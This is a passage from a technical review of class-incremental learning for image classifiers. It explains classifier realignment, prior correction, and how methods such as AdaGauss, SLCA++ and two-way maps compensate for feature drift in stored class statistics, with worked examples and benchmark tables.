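| VTAB | 84.6 | 91.7 | 95.2 |
| Cars-196 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 76.2 |

LCA improves accuracy on all seven benchmarks, by an average of 4.7 points. The gains range from 0.3 points on OmniBenchmark to 10.6 on VTAB, which both cover many kinds of images. The penalty adds between 3.5 and 4.1 points to plain alignment (middle column), which is about two thirds of the total gain on Cars-196 but only a third on VTAB.

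It is less clear whether the penalty improves other methods. In the main text, SLCA reached 89.0% on CUB-200 with the new loss and 90.0% without it, while MOS reached 93.1% on CIFAR-100 with it and 94.3% without it. But an appendix states that the new versions consistently outperform the originals on all datasets.

### When some classes are more common than others

Realignment draws the same number of samples from every class. This is right if the classes are equally common at test time, or if errors on every class matter equally. Methods that replay old classes during training can accidentally use unequal numbers. *Revisiting Prototype Rehearsal for Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* points out that they may combine a few artificial features per old class with many real features per new class.

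If the test frequencies are unequal but known, one can correct the logits without retraining the head. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class $k$ given the features $f$ is proportional to $\pi_k\, p(f \mid k)$, where $\pi_k$ is the class's share of the test images. A head trained on equal numbers of samples leaves out $\pi_k$, and one can restore it by adding its logarithm:

$$o_k' = o_k + \log \pi_k$$

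Suppose an image has logits of 1 for cat and 2 for cow, so the head gives cow a probability of 73%. If 90% of the test images show cats and 10% show cows, the corrected logits are $1 - 0.11 = 0.89$ and $2 - 2.30 = -0.30$. The head now predicts cat, with a probability of 77%.

The correction lowers the total number of errors but increases errors on the rarer class. Suppose cat features have a mean of 0 and cow features a mean of 2, both with a variance of 1. Without the correction, the boundary is at 1, and the head misclassifies 15.9% of each class. With the correction, the boundary moves to 2.1 and the overall error falls to 7.0%, but accuracy on cows drops from 84% to 46%. A system that has to find rare cows should therefore keep the equal weighting.

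The formula also requires logits on the scale used in training. SLCA's normalised loss divides the logits by their length and the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so $\log \pi_k$ should be added after this division. If the head is overconfident, its logits are too far apart, and the correction will change too few predictions.

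## What happens when the backbone changes after the statistics are stored?

Classifier alignment draws its samples from statistics that the learner computed while it still had each class's images. If later tasks train the backbone, the same images would now yield different features, but the stored mean and covariance stay as they were. This change in an old class's features is feature drift. During task $t$, the mean of class $c$ shifts by

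$$\Delta_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i} \bigl(f_t(x_i) - f_{t-1}(x_i)\bigr)$$

where $f_{t-1}$ and $f_t$ are the backbone before and after the task and the sum covers the class's $N_c$ training images. The learner has deleted those images, so it cannot compute the shift. Researchers can, by setting the old images aside for measurement only.

Outdated statistics can bring recency bias back. Suppose again that an old class has a mean of 0 and a new class has a mean of 4, both with a variance of 1. If the old class's mean has moved to 1 but the learner still stores 0, realignment puts the boundary at 2, where the head misclassifies 15.9% of old inputs and 2.3% of new ones. With the correct mean, the boundary would be at 2.5, and the head would misclassify 6.7% of each class.

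The drift raises the average error from 2.3% to 9.1%, an increase of 6.8 percentage points. Correcting the stored mean moves the boundary to 2.5, which removes only 2.4 of those points. The other 4.4 remain because the classes now overlap more. If the old class had instead moved away from the new one, to $-1$, the outdated boundary would give an average error of only 1.2%, compared with 0.6% for the best boundary.

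### Changing the backbone less

Freezing the backbone prevents drift entirely but makes the features somewhat worse. Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2024) measured this loss of quality in *Semantically-Shifted Incremental Adapter-Tuning is A Continual ViTransformer*, using linear probes trained on all the data. Their backbone was a ViT-B/16 with small trainable adapters.

| Tasks that train the backbone | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | CUB-200 |
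|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.08 | 68.42 | 33.71 | 86.77 |
| First task only | 91.33 | 78.02 | 63.53 | 89.27 |
| Every task | 92.57 | 82.02 | 65.96 | 89.86 |

Most of the benefit of training the backbone comes from the first task. Training on later tasks adds 4.00 points on ImageNet-R but only 0.59 on CUB-200, where even slight damage from drift would cancel the gain. Complete methods show a similar pattern. *Navigating Semantic Drift in Task-Agnostic Class-Incremental Learning* reports that RanPAC, which stops training its backbone after the first task, reached 92.09% on CIFAR-100 and 77.94% on ImageNet-R. The paper's own method, which keeps training the backbone, reached 91.94% and 81.88%.

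MOS and Liu et al. instead keep separate adapters for each task. A cat photograph from an earlier task then yields the same features as before, provided the network picks the right adapters. In their work on distribution drift, Rao et al. object that such methods depend heavily on this choice, need several passes through the network per image and take up more storage with every task.

A penalty on large changes can restrain the backbone more than the slow learner's small steps do alone. Rao and colleagues add a distillation loss that penalises the distance between each current image's old and new features. With supervised pre-training, this raised accuracy from 76.57% to 86.75% on CUB-200 and from 54.53% to 75.62% on Cars-196. On ImageNet-R, however, Tan and colleagues found that distillation made their network worse at new classes and worse overall. The two groups trained different added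 modules with different optimisers, and Rao and colleagues note that unconstrained training is sensitive to such settings. Distillation probably helps most when the backbone would otherwise change a lot.

### Shrinking the old means on a schedule

SLCA++ corrects the stored means without estimating anything. If the learner has finished $T$ tasks, Zhang and colleagues multiply the mean of a class from task $t$ by

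$$\lambda_t = \frac{1}{1 + 0.02\,(T - t)}$$

before drawing samples. A class from the latest task keeps its mean, while a class learned nine tasks ago has its mean scaled by $1/1.18$, or about 0.85. The reason comes from research on recognising unknown classes. A network trained with cross-entropy on a fixed set of classes tends to give shorter feature vectors to images from outside that set. During a session on cows and horses, cats are outside the set, so their features should gradually get shorter.

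The schedule assumes that every old class drifts straight toward the origin, at the same rate on every dataset. It can't help in the example above, because scaling a mean of 0 leaves it at 0. It can also increase the error. Suppose a class has a stored mean of $(3, 4)$ and its true mean has since moved to $(4, 3)$, which has the same length but a different direction. After nine tasks, the schedule puts the stored mean at $(2.54, 3.39)$, which is 1.51 away from the true mean, compared with 1.41 without the correction. Zhang and colleagues used the factor 0.02 in all their experiments, and their ablation doesn't test the shrinking separately.

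### Estimating the shift from current images

The learner can pass each current image through the backbone before and after training and see how its features moved. Semantic drift compensation, which Yu and colleagues proposed in 2020, uses these movements to estimate the shift of an old class:

$$\hat\Delta_c = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i \bigl(f_t(x_i) - f_{t-1}(x_i)\bigr)}{\sum_i \alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{\lVert f_{t-1}(x_i) - \mu_c\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\Bigr)$$

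Here, $x_i$ are the current task's images and $\mu_c$ is the old class's stored mean. The learner adds $\hat\Delta_c$ to this mean. Images whose old features were closer to $\mu_c$ get more weight, so the method assumes that neighbouring features move together. Suppose $\mu_c$ is 0 and $\sigma$ is 1. One image was at 1 and moved by 1.0, and another was at 3 and moved by 0.2. Their weights are 0.607 and 0.011, which gives an estimated shift of 0.99.

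Because the formula divides by the total weight, it returns a shift even when no image is close enough to the mean to be good evidence. If the two images had been at 4 and 5, their weights would be tiny, and the shift would come almost entirely from the image at 4. The weights are also very uneven in high dimensions. Two images at squared distances of $800\,\sigma^2$ and $820\,\sigma^2$ from the mean differ in distance by about 1%, but one weighs 22,000 times as much as the other. A larger $\sigma$ makes the weights more even, but if it is large enough, every old class receives nearly the same shift.

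Tan and colleagues applied this estimate to a pre-trained transformer and then realigned the head. On ImageNet-A, split into ten tasks, they compared heads with no alignment, alignment on outdated means, and alignment on shifted means.

| Head | No alignment | Outdated means | Shifted means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 52.13 | 56.85 | 57.77 |
| Cosine | 57.91 | 59.78 | 62.43 |

This is one of the few comparisons that separate compensation from realignment. With the linear head, shifting the means added 0.92 points, much less than the 4.72 from realignment. With the cosine head, shifting the means added 2.65 points, more than the 1.87 from realignment. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

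### Moving the whole Gaussian

A shift moves a class without changing its shape. AdaGauss, the method that Rypeść and colleagues combined with their anti-collapse loss, also updates the covariance. After each task, it trains a small network $\psi$ to turn the old features of current images into their new ones, by minimising

$$\sum_i \lVert \psi(f_{t-1}(x_i)) - f_t(x_i) \rVert^2$$

together with the anti-collapse loss. It then draws 10,000 samples from each old Gaussian, passes them through $\psi$ and stores the mean and covariance of the results in place of the old statistics. Afterwards, it discards $\psi$. If the map is linear, $\psi(f) = Af + b$, there is no need to sample:

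$$\mu_c \leftarrow A\mu_c + b, \qquad \Sigma_c \leftarrow A\,\Sigma_c A^\top$$

In one dimension, the map $0.75f + 1$ moves a class with mean 0 and variance 1 to a mean of 1 and a variance of about 0.56.

Rypeść and colleagues tested which update matters more, using a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on ten tasks and the Gaussian rule as the classifier.

| Statistics updated | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet subset |
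|---|---|---|
| Covariances only | 24.6 | 23.9 |
| Means only | 42.9 | 48.0 |
| Both | 46.1 | 51.1 |

Updating the means adds 27.2 points on the ImageNet subset, and updating the covariances adds 3.1. Drift is thus far more harmful here than in the pre-trained network of Tan and colleagues, where outdated means lower the result by less than three points.

The AdaGauss paper also measured how far the stored statistics were from the true ones, comparing its method with elastic feature consolidation (EFC), which shifts only the means, using a weighted average like the one above. AdaGauss's means were about 29% closer to the true means and its covariances about 39% closer to the true covariances. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ overall, was about 72% lower. Accuracy doesn't improve as much as the Gaussians do, since many errors in a Gaussian leave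 the class boundaries almost unchanged.

AdaGauss was more accurate than EFC on the ImageNet subset, by 3.7 points in ten tasks (51.1% to 47.4%) and 6.8 points in 20 tasks (42.6% to 35.8%). Rypeść and colleagues credit the covariances, but they took EFC's results from its original paper. *Two-Way Is Better Than One* reports 50.9% and 38.6% from a rerun of EFC, which cuts AdaGauss's lead to 0.2 and 4.0 points. The discrepancy was larger for LDC, which learns a similar map but applies it only to the means. Its published ten-task accuracy is 51.4%, but its public code gave only 41.7% under the protocol of *Two-Way Is Better Than One*.

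### Preserving the covariances during training

*Navigating Semantic Drift in Task-Agnostic Class-Incremental Learning* shifts the old means with the same weighted average, but tries to keep the covariances from changing in the first place. For each class in the current task, it computes the covariance under the old backbone. During training, a loss then compares the Mahalanobis distance $d_M$ between two images of the class before and after the change:

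$$L_{\text{cov}} = \sum_{c \in C_t} \sum_{i,j} \bigl|\, d_M\bigl(f_t(x_i), f_t(x_j)\bigr) - d_M\bigl(f_{t-1}(x_i), f_{t-1}(x_j)\bigr) \bigr|$$

The loss compares the distance between two images' features under the old and new backbones, using the old covariance to measure both. If two photographs of cows were three standard deviations apart under the old backbone, the loss penalises the new one for placing them two or four apart. The method does not update the stored covariances of old classes, on the assumption that a backbone which preserves the shape of the feature distribution for cows also preserves it for an old class such as cats.

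On ImageNet-R in ten tasks, accuracy was 79.36% for the baseline, 80.81% with shifted means, 80.70% with the covariance loss and 81.60% with both. The baseline apparently has no classifier alignment, while the other versions do, so the 1.45-point gain from the baseline to shifted means reflects both compensation and realignment. The realigned versions can be compared more directly with each other. Adding the covariance loss to shifted means gained 0.79 points, and adding shifted means to the covariance loss gained 0.90.

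### How flexible should the map be?

Rao and colleagues also learn a map from the old features to the new ones, which they call a latent space transition operator. They study how flexible this map should be for a pre-trained ViT-B/16, whose 768 features are many more than the 64 that AdaGauss used in its from-scratch experiments. The simplest version is a matrix fitted by ridge regression:

$$A = \arg\min_A \; \lVert A\tilde F_{t-1} - \tilde F_t \rVert^2 + \gamma \lVert A \rVert^2$$

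The columns of $\tilde F_{t-1}$ and $\tilde F_t$ are the old and new features of the current images, each scaled to length 1. Because of this scaling, the map can learn how the features' directions change but not how their lengths change, which is the one kind of drift that SLCA++ tries to correct.

A task with few images doesn't determine a 768 × 768 matrix well. Rao and colleagues therefore mix $A$ with the identity matrix, which leaves features where they are:

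$$A \leftarrow (1 - w)A + wI, \qquad w = e^{-n/(\alpha d)}$$

Here, $n$ is the number of images in the task, $d$ is 768 and $\alpha$ is a constant. Setting $\alpha = 1$ worked best on birds and cars when only the task's own images were available. With this setting, the identity's share is 0.1% on CIFAR-100, 4% on ImageNet-R, 35% on Cars-196 and 46% on CUB-200.

A second version adds a small nonlinear part:

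$$T(f) = c_1 A f + c_2\, \psi(f), \qquad c_1 + c_2 = 1$$

The matrix $A$ starts as the identity, $\psi$ is a small neural network, and the shares start at $c_1 = 0.9$ and $c_2 = 0.1$. Gradient descent trains all of them, with a penalty for moving $c_1$ away from 1. The learner then passes 7,680 samples per old class through $T$ and recomputes the statistics, as AdaGauss does. For comparison, Rao and colleagues used a neural network with no linear part. The table shows last accuracy with supervised pre-training, ten tasks and no distillation. For the last two rows, they fitted the map on unlabelled images from other collections as well as the current task.

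| Map | CUB-200 | Cars-196 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.57 | 54.53 | 83.14 | 68.56 |
| Neural network | 68.32 | 64.65 | 87.20 | 73.38 |
| Linear | 71.49 | 46.78 | 87.45 | 76.85 |
| Weakly nonlinear | 78.65 | 74.07 | 88.69 | 77.05 |
| Linear, with outside images | 77.02 | 73.01 | 88.73 | 78.14 |
| Weakly nonlinear, with outside images | 77.56 | 73.04 | 89.83 | 78.82 |

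On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-R, every map improves accuracy over using no map. On the bird dataset CUB-200 and on Cars-196, the linear map lowers accuracy by 5.08 and 7.75 points, respectively, while the weakly nonlinear map raises it by 2.08 and 19.54. The main text doesn't make clear whether the version without a map also realigns its head. If it doesn't, some of the gains come from realignment, but this wouldn't affect the comparison between maps.

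Rao and colleagues conclude that the right map lies between linear and fully nonlinear. Their results also fit a simpler explanation. A CUB-200 task has about 600 images, so their features can span at most about 600 of the 768 directions. In the remaining directions, the ridge penalty pushes $A$ to zero. After mixing with the identity, features there shrink to 46% of their size, and the variance of every old class shrinks to 21%. The weakly nonlinear map starts from the identity, so it probably leaves those directions roughly as they were. If this explains its advantage, the linear map should catch up once it has enough images. With outside images, the linear map comes within 0.6 points of the weakly nonlinear map on birds and cars.

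Combining compensation with distillation gives the best results. With supervised pre-training, distillation and outside images, the linear map reached 87.18% on CUB-200, 80.61% on Cars-196, 91.36% on CIFAR-100 and 79.78% on ImageNet-R, which is 1.3 to 3.2 points below joint training. On CUB-200, compensation adds only 0.43 points to the 86.75% that distillation reaches alone. Without outside images, the linear map still lowers accuracy by 2.99 points on CUB-200 and 1.91 points on Cars-196.

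### Training maps in both directions

AdaGauss and Rao and colleagues fit their maps after the backbone has finished training. *Two-Way Is Better Than One* trains them at the same time, so that the backbone and the maps can adjust to each other. One map, $A$, turns old features into new ones, and a second, $D$, turns new features into old ones. Writing $f_t$ for $f_t(x)$, the first loss is

$$L_{\text{bi}} = \lVert D(f_t) - f_{t-1} \rVert^2 + \lVert A(f_{t-1}) - f_t \rVert^2$$

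The first term is a form of distillation that AdaGauss also uses, since it keeps the old features recoverable from the new ones. The second term trains only $A$. If its gradient also reached the backbone, the two maps would work against each other, and the paper reports that accuracy then drops sharply. A second loss requires a round trip to end where it began:

$$L_{\text{cyc}} = \lVert A(D(f_t)) - f_t \rVert^2 + \lVert D(A(f_{t-1})) - f_{t-1} \rVert^2$$

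The cycle loss is meant to stop the maps from flattening features, because a map that erases a direction cannot be reversed. The paper proves a version of this for linear maps. For centred features rescaled to have identity covariance, the average error of the round trip from new features to old and back equals $\lVert AD - I \rVert_F^2$, the sum of the squared entries of $AD - I$. When this error is 0.01, the round trip cannot stretch or shrink any direction by more than 10%. The theorem constrains only the round trip, so the other loss has to prevent errors in $A$ that $D$ cancels. For example, if $A$ doubles a feature that it should leave unchanged and $D$ halves it, the cycle loss is zero even though $A$ puts every old class in the wrong place.

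After training, the method fine-tunes $A$ briefly and passes the old Gaussians through it. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, both losses helped.

| Losses | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (AdaGauss) | 46.8 | 37.9 |
| Cycle loss only | 47.8 | 39.0 |
| Two-way loss only | 49.4 | 40.2 |
| Both | 50.6 | 41.5 |

The paper also compares the stored means with the true means of the 90 old classes, computed after the last task. Its stored means were closer to the true ones than those of AdaGauss or LDC, both on average and for most source tasks. Accuracy improved over AdaGauss mainly on the earliest tasks, by about 5 to 10 points, as expected if the statistics of the oldest classes had been the least accurate.

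With a pre-trained backbone on CUB-200, the method scored 0.8 points higher than AdaGauss over ten tasks and 1.3 points lower over 20. The paper attributes this to the low learning rate usually used to train pre-trained backbones, which leaves little drift to correct.

The best map also depends on the setting. Here, replacing the neural networks with linear maps lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 4.2 points, whereas a plain neural network did badly on birds and cars in the tests by Rao and colleagues. When CIFAR-100 is split into ten tasks, each task has 5,000 images for 64 features, compared with 600 images for 768 features on CUB-200. A flexible map such as a neural network needs the larger amount of data, and features trained from scratch probably also change in more complicated ways.

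### Where the map has no data

All these estimates and maps are computed from current images but used to move old classes, which may lie elsewhere in the feature space. In the one-dimensional example, the current class is at 4 and the old class was at 0. A linear map that fits perfectly at 4 but has a slope that is off by 0.1 misplaces the old class by 0.4. A flexible map can be off by much more, because no data constrain it in regions far from the current images.

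The features of current classes also move differently from those of old classes. Training directly pushes cow and horse features apart, while cat features move only as a side effect. A map fitted on cows and horses therefore includes some separation that cat features didn't undergo. The learner can't detect such errors by testing the map on held-out photographs of cows. It could leave one current class out when fitting the map and see how well the map predicts that class, but the backbone has trained on that class too.

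*Two-Way Is Better Than One* derives a guarantee that classifications between old classes stay the same if the map's errors are small compared with the margin between the classes. The derivation assumes that a small average error on the data also means small errors in the old means and covariances. That holds if the data cover the regions where the old classes lie, but they may not. The paper acknowledges that its theory applies only where there is data.

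The outside images of Rao and colleagues are the most direct test of this weakness. Adding them raised the linear map's accuracy on Cars-196 from 46.78% to 73.01% without using labels or old images. On the bird dataset CUB-200, Rao and colleagues tried between 512 and 2,048 images from ImageNet, CIFAR-10 or SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. All three sources improved accuracy, and more images improved it further. House numbers don't resemble birds, so the images probably help more by covering additional directions than by resembling the old classes. The features of outside images also shift only as a side effect of training, as those of old classes do.

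Adversarial drift compensation makes substitutes for the missing old-class data by altering current images until the old backbone places their features near an old class's mean. It then measures how far the new backbone moves those features. In the tests in *Two-Way Is Better Than One*, this method beat semantic drift compensation by 5.9 points on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, but lost to it by 8.2 points on Tiny-ImageNet split into 20. The altered images' features don't necessarily shift as those of real old-class images would, for example when a photograph of a cow is altered to have cat-like features.

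The problem could be larger than the usual benchmarks suggest, because they split classes at random, which puts similar classes in different tasks. In a bird dataset, for example, both the old and current classes are birds. Rao and colleagues also tried a sequence of four tasks, each a whole dataset, so the learner had to infer how the features of one dataset had shifted using images from a very different one. Their maps still performed better than both the neural network and no compensation, with either kind of pre-training, and changing the order of the datasets gave similar results. This is encouraging, but each task had thousands of images, so the experiment did not test the linear map under the shortage of images that made it fail on CUB-200.

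### Errors over many tasks

Each update starts from the previous estimate, so the oldest classes accumulate the most error. Suppose each update misplaces a class by 0.1. After nine tasks, the total error is typically about 0.3 if the errors are independent and 0.9 if they all point the same way. In the example, the old class is really at 1. If an error of 0.3 puts its stored position at 0.7, the boundary is at 2.35 and 8.9% of old inputs are misclassified. If an error of 0.9 puts it at 0.1, the boundary is at 2.05 and 14.7% are misclassified, almost as many as with no compensation.

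Errors in the covariance multiply with each map. If every map shrinks a feature by 5%, a class that has gone through nine maps keeps 63% of its original standard deviation and 40% of its variance. Samples of the oldest classes would then have too little spread, and the classifier would again favour recent tasks.

The results of Tan and colleagues show neither compensation failing over ten tasks nor its benefit growing steadily. With the cosine head on ImageNet-A, shifted means scored 0.90 points higher than outdated ones after the second task and 3.37 points higher after the fifth. The gain then stayed between 2.3 and 3.4 points until the end. With the linear head, shifted means were slightly worse than outdated ones for the second, third and fourth tasks.

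More accurate maps have not slowed the loss of accuracy in longer sequences. Splitting CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks instead of ten lowered AdaGauss's accuracy by 8.9 points and the two-way method's by 9.1. A comparison in *Navigating Semantic Drift in Task-Agnostic Class-Incremental Learning* shows that drift is only one reason for this loss. All three methods below use the same pre-trained transformer.

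| Method | Treatment of drift | ImageNet-R, 5 tasks | ImageNet-R, 20 tasks | CIFAR-100, 5 tasks | CIFAR-100, 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RanPAC | Backbone fixed after the first task | 79.53 | 75.47 | 92.68 | 90.77 |
| SLCA | Slow learner, no compensation | 81.01 | 77.23 | 91.30 | 88.54 |
| *Navigating Semantic Drift* | Shifted means and covariance loss | 83.37 | 79.43 | 92.40 | 90.51 |

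On ImageNet-R, all three methods lose about four points when the dataset is split into 20 tasks instead of five, including RanPAC, whose features cannot drift after the first task. RanPAC probably declines because its backbone learns from fewer classes in the first task. On CIFAR-100, SLCA loses 2.76 points and the other two about 1.9, so outdated statistics may account for roughly one point of SLCA's decline.
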